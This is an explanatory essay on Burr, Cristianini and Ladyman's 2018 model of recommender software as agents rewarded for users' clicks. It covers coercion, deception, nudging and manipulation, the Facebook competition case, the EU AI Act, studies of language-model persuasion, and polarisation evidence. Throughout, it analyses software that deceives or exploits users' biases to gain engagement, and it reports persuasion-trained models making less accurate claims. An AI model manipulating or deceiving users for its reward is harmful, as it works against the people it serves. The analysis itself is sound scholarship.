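# Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman on how intelligent software agents steer their users

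## The paper and its model of software that is rewarded for what users do

Recommender systems are programs that select and rank items, such as videos, news stories or products, for users of a website or app. Most large ones learn what to show next from records of what each person clicks, watches or buys. The companies that run them usually earn money from the same clicks and purchases, so they have a reason to build software that prompts those actions, whether or not they benefit the user.

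In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman of the University of Bristol proposed a general way of describing this situation. They modelled the recommender as an agent that earns its reward when the user acts in certain ways, and asked how such an agent can influence the user.

Christopher Burr and Nello Cristianini worked in Bristol's computer science department, and James Ladyman worked in philosophy. The journal *Minds and Machines* published their paper online on 25 September 2018 and in its December issue. The paper came out of ThinkBIG, a project on big data that Cristianini led from 2014 to 2019 with a grant from the European Research Council. The project aimed to develop new algorithms, find new uses for them, and find ways to reduce the risks they bring to science and society. The paper was part of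 the work on risks. In *ThinkBIG*, a slide presentation from the project's last months, Cristianini listed "machine persuasion" among the results. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, mentions persuasion as one of the questions that the team worked on with philosophers.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman complained that people deal with such software every day, often without realising it, while "there is confusion about how to think about these interactions". They wanted a framework that philosophers, scientists and policymakers could share when debating the ethical, legal and social questions. They took no position on how much of this software society should use, or where, so it is fair to judge the paper by whether its distinctions help to sort real cases.

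### Software that selects, users who act

Burr and colleagues define an intelligent software agent as any program that can be described as using a model of its environment to choose actions that serve its goals, and updating that model with the information those actions bring in. They adapted this definition from the account of "learning agents" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. They then narrow their subject to agents whose environment includes the behaviour of a human user, and which reach their goals only if that user does something, such as clicking, buying, making a move in a game or going for a run. This covers fitness trackers, video games and news sites, but the running example is the recommender system.

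The interaction is a cycle. The software selects something to show the user, such as a video, an exercise or a set of products with prices, and it may also control the layout, order and timing. The user then responds, and even leaving counts as a response. The response determines the software's reward and provides information about what the user knows and likes. The software uses this information to slightly improve its model of the user before it selects again.

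Engineers had built such systems years before the paper described them philosophically. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one for the news box on Yahoo's front page. A "bandit" problem is named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the good ones by playing them. Here the machines are articles. The program uses the features of the reader and of each available article to pick one article, and receives 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show, so it must sometimes show one that currently looks second-best to find out how readers respond. Li and colleagues focus mainly on balancing this exploration against using what the program has already learned. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo, their algorithm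 drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored the differences between readers.

A single click is both the program's reward for its last choice and its evidence for the next one, so anything the click fails to capture about the reader is missing from both.

### The expected-utility model

To compare what the software is after with what the user is after, the paper describes both in the language of decision theory. An agent in some situation weighs each action it could take by the value of the possible results and by how likely each result is:

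EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′), where the sum runs over every possible s′.

Here s is the current state of the environment, such as a particular reader opening the page on a Monday morning, and a is one action from the set A of available actions, such as showing a certain article. Each s′ is a state that could follow, in this case the reader clicking or not clicking. P(s′ | a, s) is the probability that s′ follows if the agent takes action a in state s. U(a, s′) is the utility of that result, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of the action, EU(a, s), is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The agent calculates this for every action in A and takes the one with the highest expected utility, or a* = argmax EU(a, s) in the paper's notation.

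Burr and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "utility" as decision theorists do, without committing to utilitarianism or any other ethical theory. A program that earns a point per click has a utility function in this sense, and so does a reader who wants to be entertained.

The formula separates the agent's beliefs about the world, the probabilities P, from its goals, the utilities U. The ranking code that the social network X, then called Twitter, released in March 2023 comes close to this formula. Li and Gao (2026) reconstructed the code in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. A neural network predicts how likely a user is to reply to a post, repost it, like it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight (13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like) and ranks posts by the sum. The outcomes s′ in the formula are mutually exclusive, whereas a user can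 both like a post and reply to it. But if each reaction earns its weight and the rewards add up, the expected reward is the same weighted sum.

Li and Gao draw the paper's distinction between beliefs and goals in their own terms. They treat predicting a reaction as forecasting, and the weight as the platform's judgement of what that reaction is worth. X can change the weights without changing the predictions. When it published new weights in August 2026, the value of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that most major platforms use the same kind of design as Twitter's 2023 one.

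Outsiders cannot always see both a system's predictions and its goal. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the company's 2025 release and found a ranking model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The weights given to these predictions are set outside the published code, and in the release they all default to zero. Readers of the code can therefore tell which reactions the system predicts but not which it rewards, so they are missing the goal, which is the part of Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's model that matters most for their questions.

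### Shortcuts in people and in software

Nobody carries out the full calculation. The paper builds on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's argument from the 1950s that real agents choose under limits. An agent may lack information about its state, may not know all the actions open to it, and may have too little memory or computing time to compare them. It relies instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in familiar settings but can fail badly elsewhere. For example, someone choosing from millions of videos looks at the first few and judges them by title and picture.

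Some learning methods, including Q-learning, which the paper mentions, never predict what will follow an action. They estimate the reward to expect from each action in each situation and correct that estimate after every attempt. Burr and colleagues count this as a heuristic too. The Yahoo program estimated the chance of a click from a weighted sum of features, then added a bonus for articles whose estimates were still uncertain, so it did not always choose the article with the highest expected utility on its current beliefs. The paper rightly presents the expected utility formula as an idealisation that such programs approximate.

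Designers normally fix the utility function and leave the beliefs to be filled in. They can write the beliefs by hand, let a learning algorithm find them, or tune them by A/B testing, which means showing different versions to different groups of users and keeping the one that does best. (In the paper's example, Google compared 41 shades of blue for its links.) Testing or learning can produce a rule that works very well but that nobody intended, and people may have trouble working out why it works. The rule may rely on a weakness in how users choose. Anyone who knows another agent's heuristics can use them to steer it, and a program that serves millions of people gets many trials in which to find users' heuristics, while each user has only a moment to pick a link.

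### A report, a celebrity story and the gap between clicks and relevance

As a made-up example, suppose that a news site's software has room to show one item, either a careful report or a celebrity story, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The reader clicks the report with probability 0.2 and gets +3 from reading it. The reader clicks the story with probability 0.5 and gets -1 from reading it, because it wastes some time. If the reader doesn't click, both the software and the reader get 0.

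| Item shown | Chance of a click | Expected utility for the software | Expected utility for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Celebrity story | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (-1) = -0.5 |

The software shows the story because 0.5 is higher than 0.2. The reader would have done better with the report, because 0.6 is higher than -0.5. Only numbers in the same column can be compared, since the two scales have no common unit. A fully informed and perfectly rational reader would never click something worth -1. This reader does because their rationality is bounded, and they decide based on a headline and a photograph.

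More data would not help. After showing each item a thousand times, the software would have recorded about 500 clicks on the story and 200 on the report, which would be stronger evidence for choosing the story. Its records would not include the +3 or the -1. To change the result, someone would have to change the goal, for instance by raising the reward for each click on the report above 2.5. To set that number, they would need to know something about the reader that cannot be learned from clicks.

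Burr and colleagues use the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click, to stand for whatever the software is rewarded for. They complain that technical writing often treats maximising this rate as the same thing as maximising relevance to the user. In the Yahoo paper, for example, Li and colleagues introduce the problem as one of maximising user satisfaction in the long run. A page later they define the payoff as a click, and an article's expected payoff "is precisely its click-through rate". They give no argument in between that the readers who click are the ones who are satisfied.

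The substitution is practical because satisfaction is hard to observe and questionnaires annoy people, whereas clicks are free and plentiful. Clicks are often decent evidence of what a user wants, since someone who clicks on a hotel in the right town at the right price probably wanted a hotel. But a click is a proxy for satisfaction, and it records only that the item was attractive enough to click, not why. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman note that for a search engine the usual signals even reverse, because a user who finds the right link and leaves is a success, while one who lingers probably has not found it.

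Replacing clicks with another signal does not solve the problem, since the argument applies to any measure of engagement. Some signals may well be worse. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed signs that Twitter's formula left out how long a user pauses over a post, because rewarding such pauses amplifies trashy material that people cannot help staring at. Signals that require some effort from the user, or that register a complaint, seem more promising, though one would have to check case by case whether they track the user's interests better.

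The software's goal does not always conflict with the user's interests. If the reader in the example had clicked the report with probability 0.6, the same program with the same goal would have shown the report, and both would have gained. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman therefore describe the interaction as cooperative where the two utility functions agree and as having an element of competition to the degree that they differ. In chess the competition is total, since one player's win is the other's loss. Recommenders mostly fall between full cooperation and total competition, and the balance can vary by reader and by item. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "value alignment problem" for the general difficulty of making a system pursue what people value.

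### In what sense a ranking program is an agent

Burr and colleagues insist that ranking programs are agents in the sense that they make decisions according to preferences and on the basis of a representation of the environment. Yahoo's program fits this definition because its estimates represent how readers respond, its payoff ranks the articles, and it picks one. "Autonomous", applied to software, means only that the program makes this choice itself. None of this requires feelings, awareness or understanding, so calling a program an "agent" with "goals" and "beliefs" doesn't imply that it has a mind. The paper stays neutral on whether such programs are moral agents.

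The definition excludes a feed that lists posts from newest to oldest. Such a feed affects what people read, but it estimates nothing about them and never adjusts to what they do. "Model-free" learning, such as Q-learning, is a harder case because the definition requires a model of the environment. It can still fit, because the program need only be one that we can *describe* as having a model, and a list of expected rewards does represent the environment in a limited way. This seems good enough for analysing influence on users, but not every program that fits the definition will store its beliefs separately from its goals.

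Cristianini and Ladyman later explained the terms in more detail with Teresa Scantamburlo, a researcher in Venice, in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021). They call an agent goal-driven if its behaviour can be modelled as choosing by expected utility and if on average it does better than random at bringing about some outcome. The agent need not choose optimally, and a company may have set its goal. American eels, similarly, all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel responds to its own situation on the way. A thermostat arguably meets these conditions. The 2018 definition is stricter because it also requires the program to update its model from the results.

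The 2018 paper calls the software an agent, which could draw attention away from the people who choose its goal, but it also describes the utility function as reflecting the aims of whoever developed the program. On X, for example, somebody decided that a reply was worth 13.5 and later 5.0. The 2021 article by Cristianini and colleagues instead locates the agent in the recommendation algorithm together with all its users, whose choices supply the information it runs on, and says there is "no homunculus in charge". On that view, a reader who clicks the celebrity story also helps to steer the next reader towards it. The 2018 paper separates coercion, deception, trading and nudging within a simpler arrangement, in which one program faces one user.

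## Coercion, deception, trading and nudging, and where manipulation fits

The news site's software got its click by choosing which item to show. Software can get the action it is rewarded for in other ways, which Burr and colleagues sort into coercion, deception and persuasion. Coercion means denying the user certain actions or attaching conditions to them. Deception means misrepresenting the options, so that the user still chooses rationally but on false premises. Persuasion is any influence that involves neither, and Burr and colleagues pick out two important cases, trading and nudging.

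In trading, the software has some information about the user's goals and offers options that it predicts will benefit both sides. The user's gain is only a means to a click or a sale, not one of the software's own goals. In nudging, the software steers the user through biases and heuristics, without significantly changing what the options are worth. The user may end up better or worse off.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman link coercion to the set of available actions in the expected-utility model, and deception to the user's estimate of the payoffs. They don't say which part of the model trading and nudging act on, so the last two rows of the table below are a reconstruction. Before any of these changes, the report had a 0.2 chance of a click and was worth +3 to the reader, and the celebrity story had a 0.5 chance and was worth -1.

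| Kind | Part of the choice it acts on | What the news site does | Expected utility for the software | Expected utility for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The available actions | Makes a reader who came for the report open the story first | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 - 1 = 2 |
| Deception | The reader's picture of the payoffs | Gives the story a false headline, which raises the chance of a click to 0.7 | 0.7 | -0.7 |
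| Trading | The payoffs themselves | Adds a clear summary to the report, which is now worth +4 and gets a click with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Nudging | The shortcuts used to choose | Gives the story a striking but genuine photograph, which raises the chance of a click to 0.65 | 0.65 | -0.65 |

A nudge could also favour the report. If the software showed a true note saying that many subscribers had finished the report, and this raised the chance of a click to 0.55, the software's expected payoff would be 0.55 and the reader's would be 1.65. Trading need not change any payoffs. The software may just find a good option that the user would have missed, which is what recommender systems are supposed to do.

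### An unskippable advert and the option of leaving

Burr and colleagues' example of mild coercion is a promotional video that a user must watch to reach some information. They write that such users "have no choice", but elsewhere they note that a user can leave at any time. In a footnote to the postprint, they also assume that every agent has at least two available actions, since otherwise there would be nothing to decide. So the viewer does have a choice, though perhaps a poor one.

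The table shows why the case is hard to classify. The reader who must open the story first ends up with 2, which is worse than the 3 they would have got from open access but better than the 0 they would get from leaving. The condition looks like coercion when compared with open access, but like a trade for a little of the reader's attention when compared with leaving. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use. The phrase "imposing conditions" is too broad to settle this on its own, because every price is a condition on getting the goods, and Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman count purchases as trading.

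Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define coercion more narrowly, as constraining people's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. An advert before a video that is available elsewhere would rarely qualify. Burr later moved in this direction. In a chapter for Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), he and the philosopher Geoff Keeling wrote that a compulsory advert need not be coercive if both the burden of watching it and the benefit of the video are small. Demanding an email address and consent to regular messages might be coercive, especially if staying off the platform is a serious social disadvantage.

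This seems a better test, and the model can express it. Suppose using a service has a utility of +3 for a user and leaving has a utility of 0. The user will then accept any condition that lowers their utility by less than 3. If leaving would cut the user off from friends, with a utility of -5, they will accept any condition that lowers their utility by less than 8. The platform can then demand more than the service is worth, and the user would still be rational to agree.

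Search engines raise a related problem because they always leave most things out. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a system could exert coercive power by hiding results from users who rely on it to find their options. Placing an item on page nine instead of removing it may make little difference to someone who never looks past page one.

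### Facebook's terms in Germany

When the paper was being written, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was investigating whether Facebook had used its popularity to make people accept its terms on data collection. Burr and colleagues asked whether exploiting the fear of social isolation was a form of extortion, or whether Facebook had merely set terms that users were free to reject. They left the question open.

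In February 2019 the authority barred Facebook from requiring people to let it combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites as a condition of using the network. Facebook appealed, but in June 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice provisionally allowed the authority to enforce the order. The court objected that users could not choose a version of the network that used only data from their activity on Facebook itself.

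In July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's dominance does not by itself invalidate its users' consent, but does bear on whether they gave it freely. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need without giving up the service altogether, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for the alternative if necessary. Meta, Facebook's parent company, withdrew its appeal in October 2024, and the order became final.

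The legal finding was abuse of a dominant position, not coercion, so the case does not prove that the 2018 label was right. But the judges' reasoning fits the paper's account of coercion quite well. They did not accept that the freedom to leave made the terms harmless, and their remedy added an action to the user's set by letting users stay while refusing the extra data collection.

### When an emotional headline deceives

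Burr and colleagues class clickbait with misleading descriptions as deception. If the software instead uses emotional associations or social effects to draw users to an item that is worse for them, they call it nudging, "because the ISA is not *misrepresenting* the options". (ISA is their abbreviation for intelligent software agent.)

That gives clear answers at the extremes. A photograph of a weeping singer on a story about the singer's divorce is a nudge, while the same photograph on a story about a new album is deceptive if it leads readers to expect a tragedy. Many headlines fall in between. "Doctors are worried about this breakfast" may be true even if only two doctors are worried. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane tells them about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but the friend is likely to overestimate the danger.

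One could test a headline by asking whether readers would still click if they knew exactly what was behind the link. If they wouldn't, because the item is not what they expected, the headline deceived them. If they would, the emotion led them to click. The test isn't perfect, because emotion can also change what people expect. A frightening picture may lead a reader to overestimate a risk even though nothing in it is false. In the model, this nudge distorts the same estimates as a lie would. A lie differs in that the software has misrepresented something, but the expected-utility formula has no term for misrepresentation.

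An editor who writes a false headline usually knows that it is false, but a program that learns from clicks by testing twenty headlines and keeping the one that gets the most has no record of which are true, unless someone adds one. If the false headline gets 0.7 clicks per showing and the emotional one 0.65, the program will move from nudging to deception without any change in its goal. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts, which is some evidence that systems rewarded for engagement favour such material.

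### Nudges that are hard to avoid

The word "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a footnote, Burr and colleagues quote the condition that a nudge "must be easy and cheap to avoid", but their own definition requires only that the software does not coerce, deceive or significantly alter the payoffs.

Omitting the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid makes no difference for a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level, since anyone who wants cake can reach for it. It matters more for Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's digital examples, such as mobile games that monitor a player's attention and adjust just before the player loses interest and quits. The player can still quit and has not been lied to, so this is a nudge by their definition. But it is doubtful that the nudge is easy to avoid if the program has learned from millions of players when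 each type is about to leave.

Subscriptions that take one click to start and half an hour to cancel are even harder to classify. They aren't nudges under Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge must be easy to avoid. One could call the half-hour a condition on leaving, and therefore coercion, or one could treat the effort as a change in payoffs, which would mean it isn't a nudge under the 2018 definition either. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman would have done better to keep Thaler and Sunstein's condition, because it excludes this kind of friction without a debate about whether effort counts as a payoff.

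The text is also inconsistent about deception and coercion. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman define nudges as free of both, so they contradict themselves when they later give "a coercive or deceptive nudge" as an example of one that lowers both autonomy and utility. They probably slipped into the looser everyday sense, in which any design that steers people is a nudge. Readers applying the framework should keep to the stricter sense and call these cases coercion or deception.

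The four categories also leave no clear place for honest persuasion. Suppose the news site truthfully tells the reader that the report explains a tax change affecting their pension. This gives the reader a reason to click and exploits no bias. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman might call it a nudge, since they list simplified forms and reminders among popular nudges, but that would put an honest explanation in the same category as a well-chosen weeping face. Susser and colleagues keep a separate category, rational persuasion, for offering people reasons they can evaluate.

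### Where manipulation fits

Burr and colleagues have no category called manipulation, although much of the later debate uses that word. They classify by method, whereas "manipulation" usually also carries a moral judgement. The word is also hard to define, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022) suggest in *Online manipulation* that its cases may share only a family resemblance, with no set of conditions that fits them all.

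Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand their own choice. Deception is a form of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. Coercion is not manipulation, because its victims normally know what is happening. Only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label works openly and helps people correct their mistakes, whereas the cafeteria's fruit display is plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation may sometimes be justified by the good it does.

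Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that manipulation is often visible. In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation when the target saw through it, so whether an act was manipulative would depend on how alert the target was.

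Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection. They write that "attempted covertness" is central, and that a person who openly tries to guilt-trip someone has probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. This answer handles the alert victim better than Klenk allows. It works less well for the baby adverts, which succeeded even though nobody need have tried to disguise them. Klenk seems to be right about that example, at least for readers who share the intuition that the woman has been manipulated.

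On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a means of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested a lazy manipulator rather than a scheming one. He now calls it indifference. The account is broad. A program that picks whatever gets the most clicks is indifferent even when it recommends the right hotel, provided that such a program can have aims of the relevant kind. Klenk can accept this breadth more easily than Susser and colleagues could, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

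Carroll and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They describe four axes along which definitions differ, with AI systems in mind:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people in a certain way increases the reward the system gets in training.
- **Intent:** whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
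- **Harm:** whether people are worse off than they would have been without the action.

The news site's software clearly has an incentive to show the striking photograph, since it raises the click rate. The choice is fairly covert if readers don't know that software picked the photograph for its effect on people like them. Intent is doubtful, because a program that has only recorded a high click rate for such photographs has done little planning. How much the photograph harms the reader depends on what the site would otherwise have shown. The reader expects -0.65 with the photograph, compared with -0.5 with the plain story, 0 with nothing and 0.6 with the report. Someone has to choose which of these alternatives to use, and Carroll and colleagues recognise that this choice involves value judgements.

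The next table applies the three accounts to the paper's four kinds of steering. The entries for trading are inferences because none of the three covers it under that name.

| Kind | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | No, because it is open | Possibly a form of manipulation | No, a separate concept |
| Deception | Yes, a special case | Yes, if indifferent to revealing reasons | Yes, a special case |
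| Trading | No, if the terms are open | Yes, if indifferent to revealing reasons | Unlikely, if the user knows and agrees |
| Nudging | Only if hidden and exploiting a weakness | Yes, if indifferent to revealing reasons | Depends on which axes one requires |

Most of the trading in the table looks safe, but some cases are awkward, such as Burr and colleagues' example of prices that software adjusts to the individual customer. A traveller who pays £90 for a room worth £100 to them has gained, but may not know that the site offered the same room to others for £60 because it predicted that those customers would refuse to pay more. Keeling and Burr's 2022 chapter adds manipulation as a separate category. In one example, an online casino offers a man a free £50 bet if he invites a friend, and she turns out to have a history of behavioural addiction. The offer is open and he gets something he wants,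 so under the 2018 categories it would have looked like a trade. Keeling and Burr call it manipulation because the incentive leads him to misjudge what ought to matter to him as her friend.

### What the EU prohibits

European law distinguishes banned from permitted influence mainly by its effect. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where significant harm is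 likely.

Distorting behaviour can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company cannot escape the rule simply by showing that it never aimed to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent does matter, and it's not obvious how a court would apply it to a technique that a program found by trial and error. The harm condition excludes far more cases. Neither the false headline nor the photograph in the example would qualify, because a reader loses only a few minutes. A casino's software that offers free bets to people it has identified as addicted is much more likely to qualify. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

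The ban's wording does not cover ordinary coercion. A demand for data, like Facebook's, remains mostly a matter for competition and data protection law. The Act therefore applies to only the worst part of what the paper calls deception and nudging.

### Does tailoring a message to its reader work?

How much this matters depends on how well software can steer people. For evidence that nudges can adapt to the individual, Burr and colleagues rely mainly on online studies from 2017 by the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues, which reached about 3.5 million people. Adverts that matched people's level of extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Burr and colleagues called this "clear evidence" that this technique can significantly control a user's behaviour.

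Matz's team could not see each user's personality, so they chose audiences by Facebook "likes" that tend to go with a trait, and then varied the advert. For a beauty retailer, one advert for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout", while extraverts saw a slogan about dancing. These slogans give no information about the cosmetics, so nudging seems the right label.

"Control" is too strong a word for the result, though. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. An increase of half can be worth a lot to an advertiser, even on such a small base, but nearly everyone who saw the adverts bought nothing. Burr and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that most companies did not yet tailor so finely and preferred simpler nudges such as defaults.

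The studies also did not assign people to adverts at random, as Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. Facebook's software, a program of exactly the kind Burr and colleagues describe, decides who within an audience sees each advert, and it favours people who are likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one in ways that had nothing to do with the match. Matz and colleagues replied that this optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their effects. They may be right, but arguing that a bias is unlikely is weaker than excluding it by randomising.

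Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can assign people at random to a tailored or a generic message. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages written by GPT-4 this way, and found that those tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported a seemingly more alarming result in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, the model did not differ significantly from humans. This suggests that personal data helped, but the 81% figure is relative to human debaters, not to the model without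 personal data.

A much larger study from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, varied personalisation directly. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Further training for persuasiveness and better instructions mattered much more, raising the persuasive effect by up to 51% and 27% respectively. Political persuasion differs from selling products, so the study doesn't refute Matz and colleagues, but it makes it hard to treat their figures as a general estimate of what tailoring adds.

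In the same experiment, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the 2018 paper's terms, developers who optimised for persuasion also got more false claims, much as a site that rewards clicks may end up with false headlines.

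## Lasting changes in what users believe and want

Coercion, deception, trading and nudging each concern a single choice. But repeated interactions can also change users in lasting ways, because people learn from what they read and watch, just as the software learns from what they click. Burr and colleagues call these lasting changes "second-order effects". In the expected-utility model, they can alter the user's probabilities (beliefs) or utilities (wants). For example, someone who sees a burglary story every morning may come to overestimate the risk of burglary, and someone who watches comedy clips every evening may come to want them more.

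Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman describe lasting changes in users' beliefs and desires as an unintended by-product of software that is rewarded for users' immediate actions. They suggest that feedback loops could make these changes large.

### How a small change could grow

In a positive feedback loop, a change in one thing increases a second thing, which in turn increases the first, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls. "Positive" means that the change reinforces itself, not that it is good. In a negative feedback loop, the response to a change pushes things back towards where they were, as when a search engine answers a question and the user stops searching.

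One of the paper's two examples of a positive loop concerns political news. A user's beliefs influence which articles they click. The recommender treats the clicks as a sign of interest and offers more of the same. The user's beliefs adapt to this selection, which is "now perhaps more extreme". The user then clicks on more extreme articles, the recommender updates its model, and the cycle repeats.

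In the other example, a user enjoys discovering a certain type of video, so they return to the site and click on similar ones. The recommender learns from these clicks how to reward this user, so later visits become more rewarding and the user visits more often, perhaps to the point of addiction.

Both examples rely on the same argument:

1. The software learns from clicks and offers more of what the user clicked.
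2. What the software shows changes the user's beliefs or wants.
3. Each of these adjustments strengthens the other.
4. Nothing in the system stops the drift.

Software and its users can influence each other without the users' views drifting indefinitely. Suppose a week of recommendations moves a reader's views by 1 point on some scale. The software's response to this shift moves them by a further *g* points, its response to that moves them by *g*² points, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 the reader ends up 2 points from where they started, and with *g* = 0.9 they end up 10 points away. If *g* is 1 or more, the drift continues until something else stops it. Burr and colleagues say that such loops "might" lead to polarisation, but give no estimate of their strength.

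### Do recommenders narrow what people see?

The evidence available in 2018 suggested that social media and search engines increase the political divide in what people read, but not by much. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman cite a 2015 study in which Eytan Bakshy and colleagues at Facebook found that the site's ranking slightly reduced how much content people saw from the other political side, though people's own choice of friends reduced it more. They also cite a 2016 study by Seth Flaxman and colleagues of the browsing histories of 50,000 American news readers. Articles that people reached through social media or search engines were more ideologically segregated than those they reached by visiting news sites directly, yet these routes also exposed them to more opposing views. Most people went to the home pages of their favourite, usually mainstream, outlets.

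Later data from Facebook show a similar pattern. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) that the median American user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources. But news made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so a lot of the "bubble" was like-minded people posting about other things.

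The political example, however, requires the selection to become more extreme, not just narrow. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish a "filter bubble", which gives people more of what they already watch, from a "rabbit hole", which gives them increasingly extreme versions of it. Burr and colleagues call the process a filter bubble although it requires a rabbit hole, and they connect the two only with the word "perhaps".

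There is less evidence for rabbit holes. In their review of research on YouTube, Liu and colleagues report one study in which automated accounts followed recommendations and the videos became only slightly more extreme. In another, accounts that had imitated an extremist viewer's history switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon became moderate too. A 2025 audit of TikTok, which *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) summarises, found that the app offered more and more videos matching broad interests such as food and beauty, but found no rabbit holes on war or mental health. Platforms change their systems often, so these results do not show what YouTube recommended in, say, 2016.

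### Do beliefs follow the feed?

Burr and colleagues give a plausible reason to think that recommenders could have lasting effects on what users believe. A recommender shows people what they are likely to click, but people may treat this as a fair sample of what others think, and so mistake one opinion for the consensus.

Against this, Burr and colleagues report a 2017 study in which Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the people least likely to use the internet, rising more among those over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. Oddly, Burr and colleagues also cite this study to support the claim that the technology may be adding to polarisation. The finding makes it hard to blame the internet for most of the rise, but it doesn't show that recommendations leave their users' beliefs unchanged. To test whether recommendations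 change beliefs, researchers have to change what some people see and compare them with others.

Nyhan and colleagues did this in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For three months they cut the share of content from like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for a randomly chosen group. They found no measurable change on eight measures, including how extreme people's views were and how much they disliked the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically spread, so 0.12 is a small shift.)

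Liu and colleagues tested video recommendations on a site that imitated YouTube, in four experiments with 8,883 people and videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people chose up to five videos, and after each one the site offered four more. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people sequences of videos that either stayed constant or became more extreme. The recommendations affected what people chose to watch, but the researchers detected no substantial effect on attitudes. A session lasted at most half an hour, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

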